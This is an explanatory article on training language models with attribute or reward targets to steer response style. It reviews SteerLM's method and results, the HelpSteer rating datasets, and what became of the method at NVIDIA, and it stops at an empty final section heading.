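# Attribute-conditioned and reward-conditioned training for steerable response style

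## What it means to train a model on style targets

Attribute-conditioned and reward-conditioned training are ways of fine-tuning a language model to take both a prompt and an explicit description of the response the user wants. The description may specify a short response, a lot of humor or a simpler reading level. Researchers developed these methods so that one model could serve people with different tastes.

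A model could answer the question "Why is the sky blue?" by saying that air scatters blue light more than red light, so blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky. Or it could explain that air molecules are far smaller than the wavelength of light, and that scattering by particles this small is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength, so light at 450 nanometres scatters about six times as strongly as light at 700. Both answers are correct, but the short one suits a child and the long one a physics student.

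The two answers differ in their attributes, which are properties of a response that someone can rate, such as verbosity, complexity, formality or humor. The target is the value a user asks for, such as verbosity 1 on a scale of 0 to 4. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that wanting a concise definition or a detailed explanation with examples is a legitimate difference between users, unrelated to quality. The usual way of training chat models makes little allowance for that difference.

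### How ordinary training arrives at one style

Most chat models begin as models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on prompts paired with responses that people have written or selected. For each pair, it adjusts the model to make every token of the response more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate all the responses as if they were equally good. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a weakness, because SFT alone gives the model no way to tell good responses from poor ones.

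A reward model supplies the missing judgment. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model learns to give each response a score, r, that accounts for their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. As the gap grows, the higher-scoring response becomes more likely to be chosen. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Most reward models give each response a single score, but a reward model can also score several attributes at once.

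Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to change the chat model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts and responses:

r(prompt, response) − β · log [P_new(response | prompt) / P_SFT(response | prompt)]

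The β term penalizes drift from the SFT model. Later papers routinely cite *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) for this recipe. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) still describes it as the standard method, but notes that real datasets pool anonymous raters with very different tastes.

When raters disagree about style, RLHF on their pooled choices can make a model use the majority's preferred style almost every time. Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer the short answer about the sky and 40% always prefer the long one. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores the short answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which accurately reflects the split. But the model that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the SFT model's odds by exp(0.41/β). If the SFT model gave both answers equally often and β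 is 0.1 (an illustrative value), the odds become about 58 to 1, and the short answer appears 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that tuning towards a learned reward can narrow a model's behavior even when the reward supports a broader range of responses.

Pooling also discards how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled raters ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This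 helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal, but each comparison records only which response the rater preferred. A model fitted by least squares to numerical utilities from the raters would instead learn the average utility, in which a large loss to a minority can outweigh a small gain to a majority.

Users can still type "in one sentence, please", and chat models often comply. The averaging argument mainly concerns the style a model uses when nobody specifies one. Gârbacea treats prompting and training as complementary, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable preferences. Whether trained controls work better than a plain request is an empirical question.

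### Writing the target into the input

Conditioned training uses the same training method as SFT but changes the data. A person or a program adds a label describing each response in the training set, such as "verbosity 1". The model learns to produce the response given both the prompt and the label as input. After training, someone includes the label they want with their prompt, and the model produces the kind of response that had that label in training. Poor responses are also useful as training data, because the model can learn from them what low-rated responses look like.

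In notation, SFT teaches a model P(response | prompt), the probability of a response given a prompt. Conditioned training teaches it

P(response | prompt, target)

and the model still works token by token, with the target as one more thing that each token depends on. The relation between the two is a weighted sum over styles:

P(response | prompt) = Σ P(response | prompt, style) · P(style | prompt)

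*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. A model trained without labels has to infer from the preceding text which source it is continuing, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit. When the source is given as an input, the factor P(style | prompt) drops out of the prediction. In the sky example, RLHF put nearly all of that probability on the majority's style, whereas conditioning lets whoever writes the label choose the style.

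A model learns to use a label only as far as the label improves its predictions. If every response to a certain prompt is short, "verbosity 1" adds no information and the model can ignore it. Castillo and colleagues express this as mutual information. The lowest achievable training loss falls by exactly the amount of information the label provides about the coming text beyond what the context already provides. Noisy or redundant labels therefore give weak control.

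Existing systems use three kinds of input, and they ask for different things.

- **An attribute value** names a point on a rating scale, such as verbosity 1. SteerLM, a method for fine-tuning on attribute ratings, writes several of these values into one string, with entries like "humor:9" and "toxicity:0".
- **A reward level** names a band of scores, such as the top fifth. A reward model scores all the training responses, and each response gets a label for the fifth of the ranking in which it falls. A user who wants the best available response asks for the top fifth. The label concerns style only if the reward does: with a reward model for humor, the same request would mean "as funny as possible".
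- **A preference vector** gives weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and minus 0.6 for verbosity. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, use this form in directional preference alignment, which trains a model to score well on the weighted sum.

The weights in a preference vector set how much each attribute counts toward a response's score, though they are easy to misread as ratings. Suppose a long answer has helpfulness 4 and verbosity 4, and a short one has helpfulness 3 and verbosity 1. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, the long answer scores 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8 and the short one 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so the short answer wins even though it is less helpful. The user has specified how much helpfulness to give up for a shorter answer, not how long the answer should be. Target attribute values can also form a combination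 that no response to the prompt can have. Weights avoid this problem because at least one possible response always scores highest.

### Two questions to ask of each system

To check whether an output follows a target attribute value, a rater or a rating model can score the output and compare the score with the requested value. The difference is the steering error. If a user asks for verbosity 1 and receives verbosity 2, the error is one point. A preference vector doesn't specify a value for the output to match, so steering has to be tested by changing the vector's weights and checking whether the output moves in the right direction.

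Requesting a change in one attribute can change others as a side effect, as when a user asks only for a shorter answer and its helpfulness falls from 3 to 2. Some side effects are unavoidable; for example, one sentence cannot fully explain scattering. Others come from the training data. If the short responses in the data also tended to be casual, a model given only "verbosity 1" will tend to write casually too. Adding a formality value to the request can help if the data included enough short, formal responses to learn from.

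The questions need separate answers. A model that met every request for brevity with an empty reply would have excellent control of length.

### Work before 2022

Training models on style targets is older than chat assistants. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than transformers, on about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews. Each sentence had four style labels (length, personal voice, professional or colloquial manner, and whether it was descriptive) and two content labels (sentiment and theme). Some labels came from metadata and the rest from simple rules. For example, a sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my".

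The network followed most requests. Every sentence that Ficler and Goldberg requested in a personal voice had one, and 85.7% of those requested as descriptive met the rule for that label. Sentences requested at 11 to 20 words averaged 20.6, just over the limit. Some of these figures make the method look better than it is, because the same rule labelled the training data and marked the output, and a pronoun is easy to learn. Results were lower with human judges. When five judges compared a sentence generated as professional with one generated as colloquial, a majority correctly identified the professional one in 72.1% of pairs.

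Ficler and Goldberg tested their attributes one at a time, but they also ran an experiment that helps show whether the network could control attributes independently. They deleted all 75,421 training sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the network, and had it generate sentences with that combination. Every output was personal, but only 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a network trained on the full data. So the network could combine labels that never appeared together in its training data, though it followed the plot label less reliably.

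*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 gigabytes of text. Most of its control codes were based on where a text was found, so labelling took almost no effort. Given the opening "A knife", the model continued with a scream and a spider under the horror code, and with a satisfied customer's four-star rating under the reviews code. In these samples, the code strongly affects subject, tone and vocabulary together, so it is little use to someone who wants to change tone alone.

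*Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) applies style targets to conversation, using 217 named styles such as "curious", "scholarly" and "angry". The dialogue data had no style labels, so the researchers trained a classifier on another dataset and used it to label the dialogues. The classifier's accuracy on its own test set was only 13%, against about 0.5% for chance, but its labels were still good enough to learn from. The researchers then fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the style name attached to the conversation. In one version, they left the name out of a quarter of the training examples so that the model could also respond without one.

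After chatting with that version, people correctly guessed its style from five options 34.9% of the time when it had received a style and 18.2% of the time when it had not, so the control had a real but limited effect. In an early check for side effects, Smith and colleagues also asked for ratings of empathy, relevance, engagingness and humanness from 1 to 5. Only humanness changed by a statistically significant amount, falling from 4.10 without a style to 3.77 with one.

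Conditioning on a reward level came from outside language modeling. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on recorded play from Atari games and simulated robots. Before each action, the input included the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in that recording. To use the model, the experimenter entered a desired total and subtracted each reward from it as the model acted. Requested and achieved totals were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong and two of the robot tasks. In Seaquest, the model could exceed the best score in its training data when given a higher target. These results showed that ordinary supervised training could make a number in the input control how much reward the model achieved.

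Later work on these models has often requested only high returns. According to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), such a model should ideally represent a whole family of behaviors, one for each requested return. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that people generally set the initial request above the theoretical maximum, to push the model towards the highest reward it can get. This makes sense in a game, where a higher score is always better. But a reader who asks for verbosity 1 wants neither 0 nor 4, and a model that is good only at the extremes would fail that reader.

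## SteerLM: fine-tuning on attribute ratings

Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced SteerLM in October 2023 as an alternative to RLHF that would also let people adjust a model's style after training. Smith and colleagues had applied one named style at a time to casual conversation. Dong and colleagues wanted a general chat model that could write poems, plan and help with code, and that would accept several attribute values at once. A SteerLM request contains seven attribute values, each a number from 0 to 9.

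SteerLM was also meant to be easier to run than RLHF. It uses only the SFT loss, and nearly all the training data can be prepared in advance. Training pauses once to generate new responses, whereas RLHF generates them throughout.

### The four steps

The ratings came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of crowdsourced conversations. Suppose that one record pairs the question "Why do cats knock things off tables?" with the answer "Someone has to check that gravity still works." Open Assistant has human ratings of each response on 13 attributes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dong and colleagues kept seven of these and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9, so that a quality rating of 0.67 became 6. They then wrote the numbers out as text. The example string in their paper would suit the cat answer, which is funny but explains little:

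`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

Step 1 trains the attribute prediction model. This is a language model that reads the question and the answer and learns to write the string. If x is the prompt, y the response and v the string, training minimizes

L₁ = −E Σₜ log P_θ(vₜ | x, y, v₍<t₎)

Here vₜ is the t-th token of the string, v₍<t₎ is everything before it, θ is the model's parameters, and E is the average over all training records. This is the ordinary SFT loss with a set of ratings as the target text. Because the model generates the string from left to right, the helpfulness value can depend on the quality value before it.

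In step 2, the attribute prediction model rates the training data again. For each prompt and response it writes the most probable token at every position:

vₜ = argmax P_θ(vₜ | x, y, v₍<t₎)

Suppose the prediction model agrees with the human ratings of the cat answer except on humor, where it writes 8. The record now has humor:8 instead of the original 9. Dong and colleagues give two reasons for replacing human ratings with predictions. Raters sometimes misread instructions, and some are stricter than others, whereas one model applies the same standard to every response. The model can also rate data that nobody has rated on these attributes. The researchers used it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 348,600 conversations, compared with 48,800 in Open Assistant. The drawback is that after step 2, "humor:8" describes text that the prediction model would rate 8, whether or not people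 find it funny.

Step 3 is the attribute-conditioned SFT itself. The researchers take a fresh copy of the base model and move the string so that it comes between the prompt and the response. The loss is

L₃ = −E Σₜ log P_φ(yₜ | v, x, y₍<t₎)

where φ stands for the parameters of the new model. Only the tokens of the response count toward the loss. For the cat record, training makes the gravity joke more probable after the cat question and a string that includes quality:6 and humor:8. In a longer conversation, every answer has its own string, so the target can change from one turn to the next.

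Step 4 adds responses that the model writes itself. Dong and colleagues list every combination of attribute values in the training data and keep those with quality 9. For each training prompt, they pick one of these combinations at random. The cat question might get this one:

`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:4,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

The model from step 3 then writes several answers, drawing each token from the 50 most probable. The attribute prediction model rates the answers, and a second round of attribute-conditioned SFT minimizes

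L₄ = −E Σₜ log P_φ(y′ₜ | v″, x, y′₍<t₎)

where y′ is the sampled answer and v″ is its predicted ratings. If the new cat answer comes out at quality 7, its training label is quality:7, even though the request was for 9. With the requested value as the label, the model would learn to meet a request for quality 9 with an answer of quality 7. The random choice of combination has a weakness, though. A combination that suits one prompt may be an infeasible target for another, meaning that no response to that prompt could have those values.

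Dong and colleagues also argue that data for SteerLM costs about a tenth as much to collect as data for RLHF. They count 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt for RLHF, one for each pair among four to nine responses, whereas SteerLM needs one rating session per response. But rating the same responses takes four to nine sessions, so RLHF needs only 1.5 to 4 times as many comparisons as SteerLM needs sessions. The rest of the claimed saving depends on collecting SteerLM's ratings only once, while RLHF developers collect new comparisons as the model improves. This assumes that the attribute prediction model stays accurate on the better responses of later models.

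### Results on quality

Most of the paper's experiments measure how good the answers are. Dong and colleagues used the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 single-turn prompts covering areas such as general knowledge, coding and role-play. GPT-4 compared two models' answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 10, repeating this with the answers in reverse order because the order can affect the scores. The researchers always asked SteerLM for 9 in quality and helpfulness and 0 in the other five attributes.

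The main SteerLM model, with 43 billion parameters, scored 655.75 out of 800, which was 104.2% of the 629.25 that ChatGPT 3.5 scored in the same comparisons. A smaller version based on Llama 2 13B reached 102.6% of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Guanaco 65B, which other researchers had trained with SFT on only the top-rated Open Assistant responses, reached 102.4%. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters reached 94.2% after RLHF on Open Assistant data.

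Human raters gave SteerLM a smaller lead. Twelve university-educated volunteers with coding backgrounds ranked answers from SteerLM 43B, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco 65B without knowing which model had written which. Dong and colleagues converted the rankings into Elo ratings, where a higher rating means a higher expected share of wins. SteerLM received 1040, ChatGPT 981 and Guanaco 977, which gives SteerLM an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

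Length may explain part of SteerLM's lead, because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this but conclude that the bias was slight, because SteerLM also led among the human raters. That conclusion holds only if the human raters did not favor long answers too.

The results are also weak evidence that SteerLM trains better models than RLHF does. None of the RLHF models in the comparison started from SteerLM's 43-billion-parameter base model, so some of the difference may come from the base models. ChatGPT 3.5 was a strong baseline in 2023, but much better models have since replaced it.

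The ablation study shows more clearly what each part of the method contributes, because it adds the parts one by one to the same base model.

| Version | ChatGPT 3.5's score | Model's score | Model as % of ChatGPT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all of Open Assistant, without labels | 663.50 | 528.50 | 79.7 | – |
| Add human attribute ratings as labels | 644.00 | 619.50 | 96.2 | 16.5 |
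| Add fine-tuning on the 3,400 top-rated samples | 646.75 | 634.75 | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| Replace human ratings with predicted ones | 632.50 | 649.75 | 102.7 | 4.6 |
| Add HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity | 623.25 | 646.00 | 103.7 | 1.0 |
| Add step 4 | 629.25 | 655.75 | 104.2 | 0.5 |

The labels account for 16.5 points of the 24.5-point gain, or about two-thirds. This supports the argument that poor responses are useful training data as long as they are labeled as poor.

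The last two gains are less secure. When the researchers added HH-RLHF, their model's score fell from 649.75 to 646.00, and the percentage rose only because ChatGPT's score fell further. GPT-4's scoring was consistent to within 0.2% when it judged the same answers again, but that doesn't measure how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. The 0.5-point gain from step 4 could easily be chance.

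The ablation provides evidence about quality but very little about control of style. Every labelled version received the same request, so the experiment cannot show whether a request for quality 3 or 6 would have produced an answer of that quality. A model that responded to quality:9 with its best answer and ignored the other six attribute values could have scored just as well.

The benchmark gives a reason to doubt one of those numbers, the creativity value of 0. Dong and colleagues say that most of the Vicuna prompts call for creative and verbose answers and that SteerLM is strong on them, yet it answered all of them at that setting. The creativity value may have had little effect, or Open Assistant's raters may have used "creativity" for something narrower than the ability to write a good story. The paper has no test that distinguishes these explanations.

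### Evidence on toxicity and humor

Dong and colleagues tested control on two of the seven attributes. For toxicity, they randomly chose 100 conversations from the most inappropriate category of Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model, and used only the opening turns as prompts. SteerLM 43B answered each prompt with toxicity set to 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, then scored the answers from 0 to 1.

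| Requested toxicity | Average Perspective score | Change from the previous setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | – |
| 3 | 0.086 | +0.023 |
| 6 | 0.096 | +0.010 |
| 9 | 0.104 | +0.008 |

Each higher toxicity setting produced a higher average toxicity score. At setting 0, the average was slightly below ChatGPT 3.5's 0.066 on the same prompts. But going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the average by only 0.041 on a 0-to-1 scale, and more than half of that increase came between 0 and 3. Moving from 6 to 9 made almost no difference to the average.

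The paper also gives no measure of spread, so readers can't tell how individual answers changed. An average increase of 0.041 could mean that every answer became slightly ruder, or that 95 answers stayed the same and five became extremely toxic. Game developers and anyone worried about misuse would want to know which.

It is also impossible to calculate a steering error, because the requests use SteerLM's scale from 0 to 9, Perspective uses a different scale, and the paper doesn't specify which Perspective score should correspond to toxicity 6. Rating the outputs with the attribute prediction model would have put both on one scale, but that model also produced the training labels, so its ratings might repeat their mistakes. Human ratings on the original Open Assistant scale would have been a better check.

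The small range may partly come from the other values in the request. SteerLM's default string sets quality to 9 and both violence and not_appropriate to 0. If the researchers changed only the toxicity value, as their description suggests, their most extreme request was for a highly toxic but entirely appropriate response. Few training examples probably fit that description. Raising toxicity, violence and not_appropriate together might have changed the output more, but the researchers couldn't then have attributed the change to toxicity alone.

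One of the two prompts used to test humor asked for a joke. SteerLM told one with humor set to 9, but at 6 or lower it answered "I don't know any jokes." Dong and colleagues suggest that this could suit a chatbot with a formal persona. It is still a poor result for a graded control, because 6 is well above the middle of the scale and someone who chose it would probably expect a mild joke. The answer is also false, since the same model tells a joke at 9, and it doesn't help a person who asked for one. So lowering humor also reduced helpfulness, at least for this prompt. Some conflict between the two was unavoidable, because an answer with no humor can't be a good response to a request for a joke.

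Humor increased clearly and more smoothly on the other prompt, "What's a good way to spend a day?" With humor set between 0 and 3, the model produced a long list of activities. At 6 it added a remark about remembering to brush your teeth and go to bed at a reasonable hour, and at 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" But a value of 6 led to a joke on this prompt and a refusal on the earlier one, so the same value did not produce a fixed amount of humor.

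Neither test measured side effects systematically. Dong and colleagues did not report whether the more toxic answers were also shorter or less helpful, or how the humor setting affected quality over a larger set of prompts. They did not vary creativity or violence. The seven attributes did not include verbosity or complexity, so users of the first version of SteerLM could ask for a shorter or simpler answer only in the prompt.

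The paper therefore shows that two of the values affected the output in the expected direction. It does not establish how closely a SteerLM model follows a requested value, or how far one attribute can change while the others stay fixed. The researchers even prioritized quality when selecting a training checkpoint, keeping the one that scored highest for it on held-out data.

### Who may set which attribute

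RLHF fixes a model's tolerance for toxic or violent language during training, whereas SteerLM lets someone set it as a number for each response. In their ethics statement, Dong and colleagues defend this setting because a game character may need to be hostile in some scenes, and red teams, who test systems by attacking them, may need a supply of toxic text. They accept that malicious users could also exploit it.

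The SteerLM paper proposes that developers keep control of all the attributes, while users control only some unless they can demonstrate an acceptable reason for needing more. For example, a company could let its customers choose the level of humor but keep toxicity at 0. The paper argues that giving developers explicit control over a model's values is better than imposing values they cannot change.

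This limit works only if the company controls the input. A hosted service can write the attribute string itself and let the user set only the humor value, but it would also have to remove any attribute string the user typed into the prompt. But NVIDIA published the weights of the Llama 2 13B version, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can request any values. The only effective limits on such a model come from its training data and the choice of attributes.

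Dong and colleagues left out Open Assistant's ratings for hate speech and personal information because they thought nobody should want those values to be anything but false. As a result, users can't explicitly request either hate speech or its absence, and the researchers had not filtered any responses out of the dataset. By contrast, NVIDIA's launch announcement includes a tutorial with a smaller model, where the request has twelve values, including one for hate speech and one for sexual content, both set to 0. This lets a developer explicitly ask for clean output, but anyone who can edit the string can raise those values.

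How much this matters depends on how strong the controls are. In the toxicity test, the highest setting had a small average effect, so an abusive user would have gained little from it on most prompts. A game developer who wanted a convincing villain would also find it too weak. NVIDIA's announcement nevertheless lists game dialogue first among SteerLM's applications, followed by education, business software for different teams, and the reduction of unwanted bias. A later version with stronger control would serve these uses better but would also make the question of access more serious.

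The joke example raises a separate question of what should happen when the string and the prompt conflict. The user explicitly asked for a joke, the string specified little humor, and the output followed the string. If a developer sets the string and a user writes the prompt, the developer's setting overrides the user's request. This may be right for toxicity, but it makes less sense for harmless matters of taste, where the user has just said what they want.

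### What happened to SteerLM at NVIDIA

NVIDIA supported SteerLM in its software for about a year and a half. According to NVIDIA's *Changelog*, in October 2023 the company added support for deploying a SteerLM version of Nemotron 8B, an NVIDIA model, to NeMo, its framework for training language models. In November, NVIDIA released NeMo-Aligner, an open-source toolkit that included SteerLM. By May 2024, NVIDIA's *NeMo Aligner* page listed SteerLM first among its methods and offered free access to a SteerLM chat model based on Llama 2 70B. The paper about the toolkit, *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), presented SteerLM as one of four major approaches to alignment. Another was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

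The method had changed by release 25.02. NVIDIA's tutorial for that release, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, has nine attributes, which now include verbosity and complexity from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. Its example request uses a rating of 4 where the original paper would have used 9. A regression model that outputs the ratings as numbers replaces the language model that wrote them as text. The tutorial skips step 4 for simplicity, which should lower the score only slightly if the 0.5-point gain in the ablation is a good guide. By then NVIDIA had also added a revised method, SteerLM 2.0, to the toolkit.

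Release 25.02 was the last to include any of this. NVIDIA deprecated NeMo-Aligner in release 25.04 and replaced it with a new library, NeMo RL. According to a copy of the toolkit's README in the software index Ecosyste.ms (*nemo-aligner*), NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining the code on May 15, 2025, and recommends that users switch to NeMo RL.

NVIDIA did not carry SteerLM over to NeMo RL, whose 2026 documentation lists nine algorithms, including several forms of reinforcement learning, DPO and plain SFT. NVIDIA's developer guide *Choose an RL Alignment Step* offers a choice between DPO, RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Elsewhere, NVIDIA advises developers to try prompting and then SFT when a model doesn't follow a format, and to use RLHF or reward modeling for subtler human preferences.

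NVIDIA's recent models follow the same pattern. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a December model, describes SFT, reinforcement learning across many tasks at once, and then RLHF. The controls it mentions turn the model's reasoning on or off and limit how much it does, but they don't set the style of the answer. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a separate stage for software engineering, and RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. Neither outline includes attribute-conditioned SFT.

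These documents do not explain why NVIDIA dropped SteerLM, and they report no experiment in which it failed. NVIDIA retired the whole toolkit that contained SteerLM, including its older code for RLHF and DPO. But its new library supported RLHF and DPO and not SteerLM, which suggests that demand for SteerLM was low or that NVIDIA's priorities had changed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes its training as NVIDIA's first effort to scale up reinforcement learning after pretraining, a kind of training that SteerLM was designed to avoid.

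Developers can still use SteerLM without NVIDIA's support. They can run release 25.02 or earlier, or write attribute strings into their own data and train with any SFT software, since the original method uses only SFT. They would still need ratings for the attributes they want to control.

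## HelpSteer: what the ratings measure and how they correlate

The first version of SteerLM used Open Assistant's ratings, which cover humor and toxicity but not length or difficulty. In November 2023, NVIDIA released its own dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in which people rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The definitions of these ratings determine what a user gets by asking for a complexity of 1. The correlations between the ratings affect which combinations of values a model can learn.

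### The 2023 ratings

NVIDIA's researchers had noticed that models trained on Open Assistant sometimes gave inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy responses. The models were also weak at tasks that come with a reference text, such as summarizing a document, so the researchers collected 10,459 prompts that included many such tasks. Scale AI, a data-annotation company, wrote about half of the prompts, and the rest came from templates. A 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model then generated four responses to each prompt. The prompts average about 2,500 characters because many include a document, while the responses average about 500.

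About 200 raters in the United States scored the responses, after a training course and a test on 35 samples. The guidelines define helpfulness as how useful the response is overall. Correctness covers both factual accuracy and completeness, so a response loses points for leaving out something the prompt asked for. A coherent response is easy to follow, does not contradict or repeat itself, and keeps a consistent style. The other two scales describe style more directly:

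| Rating | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Children can understand it | As concise as possible |
| 1 | Needs some elementary or middle schooling | Short, but with a little left to cut |
| 2 | A high-school graduate can probably follow it | Average length for the prompt |
| 3 | A college student of the subject could have written it | Long, but with room for more detail |
| 4 | An expert could have written it | Very long, wordy or full of extra detail |

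Verbosity ratings depend on the prompt. For a yes-or-no question, "Yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Two responses of the same length can therefore have different ratings, so a character count is only a rough check on whether a model has followed a verbosity target. The scale also doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. Either can be rated 4, so a user who wants a thorough answer has to ask for high helpfulness as well.

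Complexity is the closest of the five attributes to a level of expertise, but it combines several things. The lower ratings describe who could read the response, while the higher ones mostly describe who could have written it. The guidelines emphasize vocabulary and sentence structure, but the paper defines complexity as intellectual depth. An explanation of relativity in short, plain words could score low on vocabulary and high on depth, so a physicist who wants plain writing about advanced physics can't request it with a single complexity value.

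HelpSteer has no rating for formality or humor. Wang and colleagues argue that humor adds nothing to a task such as text classification and can be harmful in formal business settings. They kept some control over humor by also training their attribute prediction model on Open Assistant, which has no formality rating either but added quality, humor, toxicity and creativity to the five HelpSteer attributes.

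Only one person rated each response in the final HelpSteer data, so it cannot be used to measure how well raters agree. The paper reports an agreement score of 0.383, but that comes from a separate test in which 12 volunteers ranked the outputs of finished models.

### More raters in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which NVIDIA released in June 2024, keeps almost the same attributes and 0-to-4 scales as the first dataset but changes nearly everything else. More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and about 29% have several turns. Each of the 10,681 prompts has two responses, for a total of 21,362. Several generations of NVIDIA models wrote most of the responses, and the rest came from Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and from human writers. The researchers also used SteerLM with randomly chosen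 attribute values to make the styles more varied.

About 1,000 people rated the responses, with at least three rating each one. If their helpfulness ratings for a response differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them apply the scales consistently.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

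| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Complexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.342 | 0.293 | 0.169 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.536 | 0.416 | 0.387 |
| Final data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.548 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

The improvement comes partly from clearer guidelines and partly from selection. The researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most and removed raters who often disagreed with others. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples where helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. These steps excluded about half of the ratings, so the final figures overstate how well two randomly chosen raters would agree.

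Agreement on complexity and verbosity is still much lower than on helpfulness. Some of the gap may arise because these ratings vary less, since κ tends to be low when most responses deserve similar scores. Each final label averages the remaining raters' scores, which reduces the noise. If we treat κ as the correlation between two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a three-rater average a reliability of about 0.92 for helpfulness, 0.78 for verbosity and 0.69 for complexity. The labels that a style control needs most are therefore among the least reliable, which limits how precisely a model can follow a style target.

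### How the attributes relate to helpfulness

Both papers report how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means two ratings rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | HelpSteer: correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer2: correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer: average (standard deviation) | HelpSteer2: average (standard deviation) |
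|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 2.84 (0.99) | 2.96 (1.27) |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 3.30 (0.77) | 3.64 (0.65) |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 1.44 (0.82) | 1.70 (0.70) |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 1.53 (0.93) | 2.00 (0.76) |
| Response length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 | 497 (427) | 1,493 (1,066) |

Helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same rating, so asking for a 4 on both adds little to asking for a 4 on one. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their 0.853 correlation). Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%. In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89%.

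Complexity and verbosity correlate much less with helpfulness, and verbosity has almost no linear relationship with it in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new raters were less influenced by length. That's possible, but the prompts, the models and the number of raters also changed. Stronger models wrote responses three times as long, and an extra paragraph probably helps less when the answer is already complete.

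Raters could also have cared about length even if the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is near zero. If they disliked both very short and very long answers, helpfulness ratings would rise and then fall as verbosity increased, and the two trends could cancel out in the correlation.

The correlation tables omit the pair that matters most for style, complexity and verbosity. The rated examples in the HelpSteer2 guidelines suggest that the two may be correlated. A one-word answer is rated 0 on both, and a long list of eczema treatments is rated 4 on both. These few examples are weak evidence, but raters learned the scales from examples like them.

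### Why correlation limits control

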